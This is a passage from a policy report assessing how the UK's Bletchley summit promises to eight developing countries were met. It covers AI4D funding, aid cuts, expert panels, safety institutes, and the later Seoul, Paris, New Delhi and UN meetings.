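Spending started slowly, and by April 2025 the UK had paid out about £6.5 million, an eighth of its commitment at the time. The table compares four of the goals the UK announced at Bletchley with the progress it has reported.

| Goal announced in November 2023 | Reported progress |
|---|---|
| At least 8 AI labs at African universities, new or expanded | 10 with British support by April 2025, though those in Nigeria and Ethiopia had yet to open |
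| Sound AI regulation in at least 10 countries | Researchers with AI4D grants had helped to draft six national AI strategies by April 2025 |
| AI that works in 46 African languages | A hub for 40 languages, announced in February 2026 |
| Lower barriers for African innovators | 13 innovators mentored by April 2025; a computing hub in Cape Town announced in February 2026 |

The programme has come closest to meeting its goal on laboratories. It was further from its second goal than the number of national strategies suggests, because a strategy is not yet a regulatory framework. The officials who run the programme also led the review that gave it an A+, and most of their targets were for numbers of activities, such as events, publications and grants.

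Kenya has benefited the most of the three African signatories. It has a laboratory, a policy centre for East Africa and a research network on food security. One project there uses animated figures to translate spoken English into Kenyan Sign Language. Rwanda also has a laboratory. The UK had promised Nigeria postgraduate research and datasets, but the Nigerian laboratory was still "soon to be established" 17 months after the summit. By then, researchers with AI4D grants had contributed to Nigeria's AI strategy, and others had worked with women farmers on a tool for growing and selling the Nsukka yellow pepper.

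Nigeria's minister, Bosun Tijani, had welcomed the prospect of inclusive datasets. A laboratory in Ghana has since made a dataset of the kind he probably had in mind, by recording people from different regions reading the same three English texts. Developers can use the recordings to train speech software to recognise those speakers' accents, but a Nigerian company would still need recordings of Nigerians.

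All this had reached few people directly by April 2025. The FCDO counted 1,100 beneficiaries, all users of tools from the programme's first phase, and 19 graduate students. Only one product, also from the first phase, had spread widely enough to count as "scaled". It is a service from the health charity Jacaranda Health that sorts mothers' messages by urgency. The review covers only the first of five years, and a laboratory may take longer than that to produce anything useful. The review also warns that a sudden rise in funding could overwhelm the few African institutions able to manage it.

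Rwanda's minister, Paula Ingabire, had wanted Africans to produce AI as well as use it. Laboratories, local datasets and shared computers help with that, but they do not give anyone access to a frontier model or the means to build one, neither of which the UK had promised.

The other five states have received much less. IDRC says the Asian expansion serves low- and lower-middle-income countries, which on a strict reading excludes Indonesia, an upper-middle-income country. However, a new observatory on responsible AI is meant to cover all of South and South-East Asia, including India. In Latin America, the programme supports a network for research on AI in health but none of the university laboratories.

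### Did British aid cuts affect it?

In February 2025 the UK decided to reduce aid to 0.3% of national income by 2027 and spend the money on defence. British aid will fall by 42% between 2023 and 2027-28, according to *UK aid spending to 2029* (2026), a report by ICAI, the official aid watchdog. Aid that the UK gives directly to Africa will fall by 56% between 2024-25 and 2028-29, according to *UK aid to Africa cut by more than half* (2026) by Bond, a network of British development charities.

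The cuts do not seem to have reduced AI4D's own funding so far, since the UK raised its commitment from £53 million to £58 million after deciding on them. The UK has also announced a related programme that will use AI to speed up scientific discovery, according to FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs*.

But it is unclear whether the budget for the coming years will cover this commitment. The foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, did not mention AI4D when she presented the new spending plans in March 2026 (UK Parliament, *Official Development Assistance (ODA) programme allocations 2026/27*, 2026). In *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, Vota (2026) found only one budget line for digital technology in those plans, worth £70 million over three years. He could not establish whether AI4D's funding comes from that line, but estimated that if it does,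 the programme would use about half of the money.

The cuts also affect aid outside the programme. ICAI found that by 2028-29 Kenya and Rwanda will each receive only £5 million a year in British country aid, and Indonesia will receive none. The UK is ending such aid to all G20 countries except Türkiye, including India and Brazil. Nigeria will keep a larger allocation. If clinics in rural Kenya lose their funding, a chatbot that advises pregnant women there to see a nurse will be of little use.

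American support has already ended. USAID, the United States' aid agency, had put money into a computing initiative before the agency's restructuring in 2025, but IDRC now lists only Canada, the UK, Germany and the Gates Foundation as partner funders.

### A voice in the science

The State of the Science report did more to meet the request for participation, because every country at Bletchley could nominate an expert to its advisory panel. As a result, all eight states had a member on the panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report. Their members included Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho of the University of São Paulo and Crystal Rugege, who ran a technology policy centre in Rwanda.

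Panel members commented on drafts of the report, but the chair, Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and his writers decided what it would contain. The report's subject also remained the risks of general-purpose AI. A panel member from Kenya could, for example, ask the writers to consider how well safeguards work in Swahili, but could not turn the report into a study of how Kenya might obtain computing power.

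More than 100 experts compiled the report's 2026 edition, and more than 30 countries supported it, including Indonesia, according to Antara (2026). Indonesia's deputy minister, Nezar Patria, used it that May to argue that safety must be a core part of AI development. He had talked mainly about access and present harms at Bletchley, and the report gave him a reason to take up safety, the host's subject. He again included disinformation and the concentration of technological power among the dangers.

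### Safety testing in Kenya, India and Brazil

A smaller group of governments had said in the safety testing statement that they would "look to support" testing skills in developing countries. Kenya came closest to benefiting. It joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as the only African member at the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya News Agency reported that members spent two days on technical questions, including how to test the large models that many products depend on and how to deal with AI-made images and text.

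The connection with Bletchley is indirect. The UK announced its own institute around the time of the summit and other rich countries copied it, but governments agreed to link the institutes in a network only at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Kenya seems to have joined the network before it had an institute of its own. The Brazilian think tank CEBRI counts eight institutes from the period between Bletchley and the Paris summit of February 2025, none of them in Kenya. Membership lets Kenyan officials learn how others test models and suggest what to test, but it does not supply the engineers and computers needed to run such tests in Kenya.

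AI4D does not fill this gap either, because none of the six kinds of output the FCDO measures is the ability to test advanced models. The UK came closer to filling it in October 2025, when its new projects for Africa included a hub for AI safety, security and peace, according to the UK government.

India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. It works through universities and research bodies instead of one central laboratory. India had not been a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, and it set up its own institute as part of its national AI programme, so Bletchley was at most an example to follow.

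In a paper that CEBRI published in 2025, the research institute ITS Rio proposed an "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute" for Brazil that would advise government and companies without regulating them. It would adapt testing methods from abroad, connect Brazilian research centres and join the discussions of the existing institutes. ITS Rio wanted it to be independent, with neither the state nor industry in sole control. Brazil's national measurement institute, Inmetro, had already created its own AI centre.

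The word "opportunities" was a deliberate departure from the British model. According to the paper, critics thought the first institutes treated safety too much as a matter of existential threats and neglected questions such as fairness and competitiveness. Some ministers implied something similar at Bletchley, though the paper gives the view of researchers, not of Brazil's government. Microsoft, which sells AI and would benefit from faster adoption, paid for part of the work.

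### From Bletchley to Seoul

Documents on the next summit differ on how many of the eight states took part. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 participating governments, including only three of the eight. The ministerial statement of 22 May 2024, which 27 countries and the European Union joined, names seven of them.

| State | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul list of participants | Seoul ministerial statement |
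|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | No | No |
| Kenya | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rwanda | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Philippines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chile | Yes | No | Yes |

The ministerial statement is a better guide than the list to who took part. Patria offered in Seoul to host a forum for the Global South, so Indonesia took part even though the list omits it. Only Brazil is missing from both documents. Its reasons are unknown, but it was chairing the G20 that year and had not withdrawn from international discussion of AI in general. Mexico joined the statement, so the number of Latin American countries stayed at two. The Seoul summit therefore kept most of the eight states but added few others.

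The wording improved more than the attendance, and inclusivity was now an official theme. Ministers said they were "committed to promoting AI education", including through capacity building. At Bletchley, the signatories had only welcomed policies that "could help". Ministers also recognised a need for joint research with developing countries and for safety tests that take account of different languages and cultures. The scope of safety had also widened to "the full spectrum of AI risks", almost the same phrase that Kamala Harris had used in London.

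But the ministers again named no sum, donor or deadline. They promised to make AI resources easier to obtain "while respecting and safeguarding intellectual property rights". Under that qualification, the technology transfer Indonesia requested depends on whether the companies that own the technology choose to share it.

### Paris and New Delhi

India co-chaired the Paris summit of February 2025 with France, a larger role than any of the eight states had held at Bletchley or Seoul. The agenda also moved closer to what many of them wanted. CEBRI describes a shift in Paris from risk towards innovation, investment and sustainability. President Emmanuel Macron promoted France's nuclear-powered data centres, but these offered little direct help to countries that had neither reactors nor data centres. Brazil's foreign minister asked at the summit for adequate representation of developing countries,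 evidently because he thought they still lacked it.

Delegations from more than 80 countries attended India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Rai, 2026), compared with 28 countries at Bletchley. IDRC reported that more than 100 countries were invited. This did much to meet the request for wider participation. India was responsible for it, since the UK had promised only that the summits would continue, but India's summit was the fourth in that series and depended on it.

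India also tried to move the discussion from a narrow view of AI safety towards development and deployment, according to ISAS (2026), a South Asian studies institute in Singapore. Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for AI governance to put the priorities of the Global South at its centre. He also presented India's digital public infrastructure as a model for AI. His minister is not known to have mentioned this infrastructure at Bletchley.

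Modi still gave catastrophic risk some attention. According to PMIndia's *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he cited the "paper clip problem", a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paper clips uses up all the world's resources. None of the ministers from the eight states is known to have described loss of control so plainly in 2023.

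India widened access at its own expense. Modi said that 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models, were already available through a national programme, with 24,000 more to come within six months. Start-ups can rent them cheaply. The programme also offers more than 7,500 datasets and 270 AI models. It shows what a large developing country can do without help, but few of the other seven states could afford to copy it.

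Patria was still asking for access when he spoke in New Delhi. He said that AI's effects remained unevenly distributed and that people needed "meaningful access", according to RRI's *Indonesia Joins Global South, Pushes AI as a Public Good* (2026). He meant technology that solves people's problems in areas such as health and education, since more than 80% of Indonesians were already online.

### Indonesia's universal forum

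Patria had also wanted AI discussions to be open to all countries, on the model of the UN. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Rebecca Finlay, a co-chair who had also chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, said 170 countries were present, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of one session.

The dialogue resembles what Indonesia asked for, but it did not result from the summit. UN members agreed to it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, after advice from an expert body that the secretary-general had set up a few days before Bletchley. Indonesia's 2023 request was at most one of many similar requests.

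The new forum is also weaker than the one Patria may have hoped for. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, presented it as a way for countries to learn from one another, not as a "top-down platform". Governments could ignore both the forum and his proposals, which he called guideposts with no fixed plan behind them. One proposal was to connect national "sandboxes", in which companies try out AI products under a regulator's supervision, so that a test in one country could provide evidence for another.

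Figures cited in the same session show that little had changed outside the meetings themselves. Citing a UN scientific assessment, Costa Rica's representative, the other co-chair, said that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, still had no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. She said that the United States and China had about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and that Africa had attracted 3% of global data-centre investment in 2024. She proposed that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and a common way to report AI incidents before the next dialogue in 2027.
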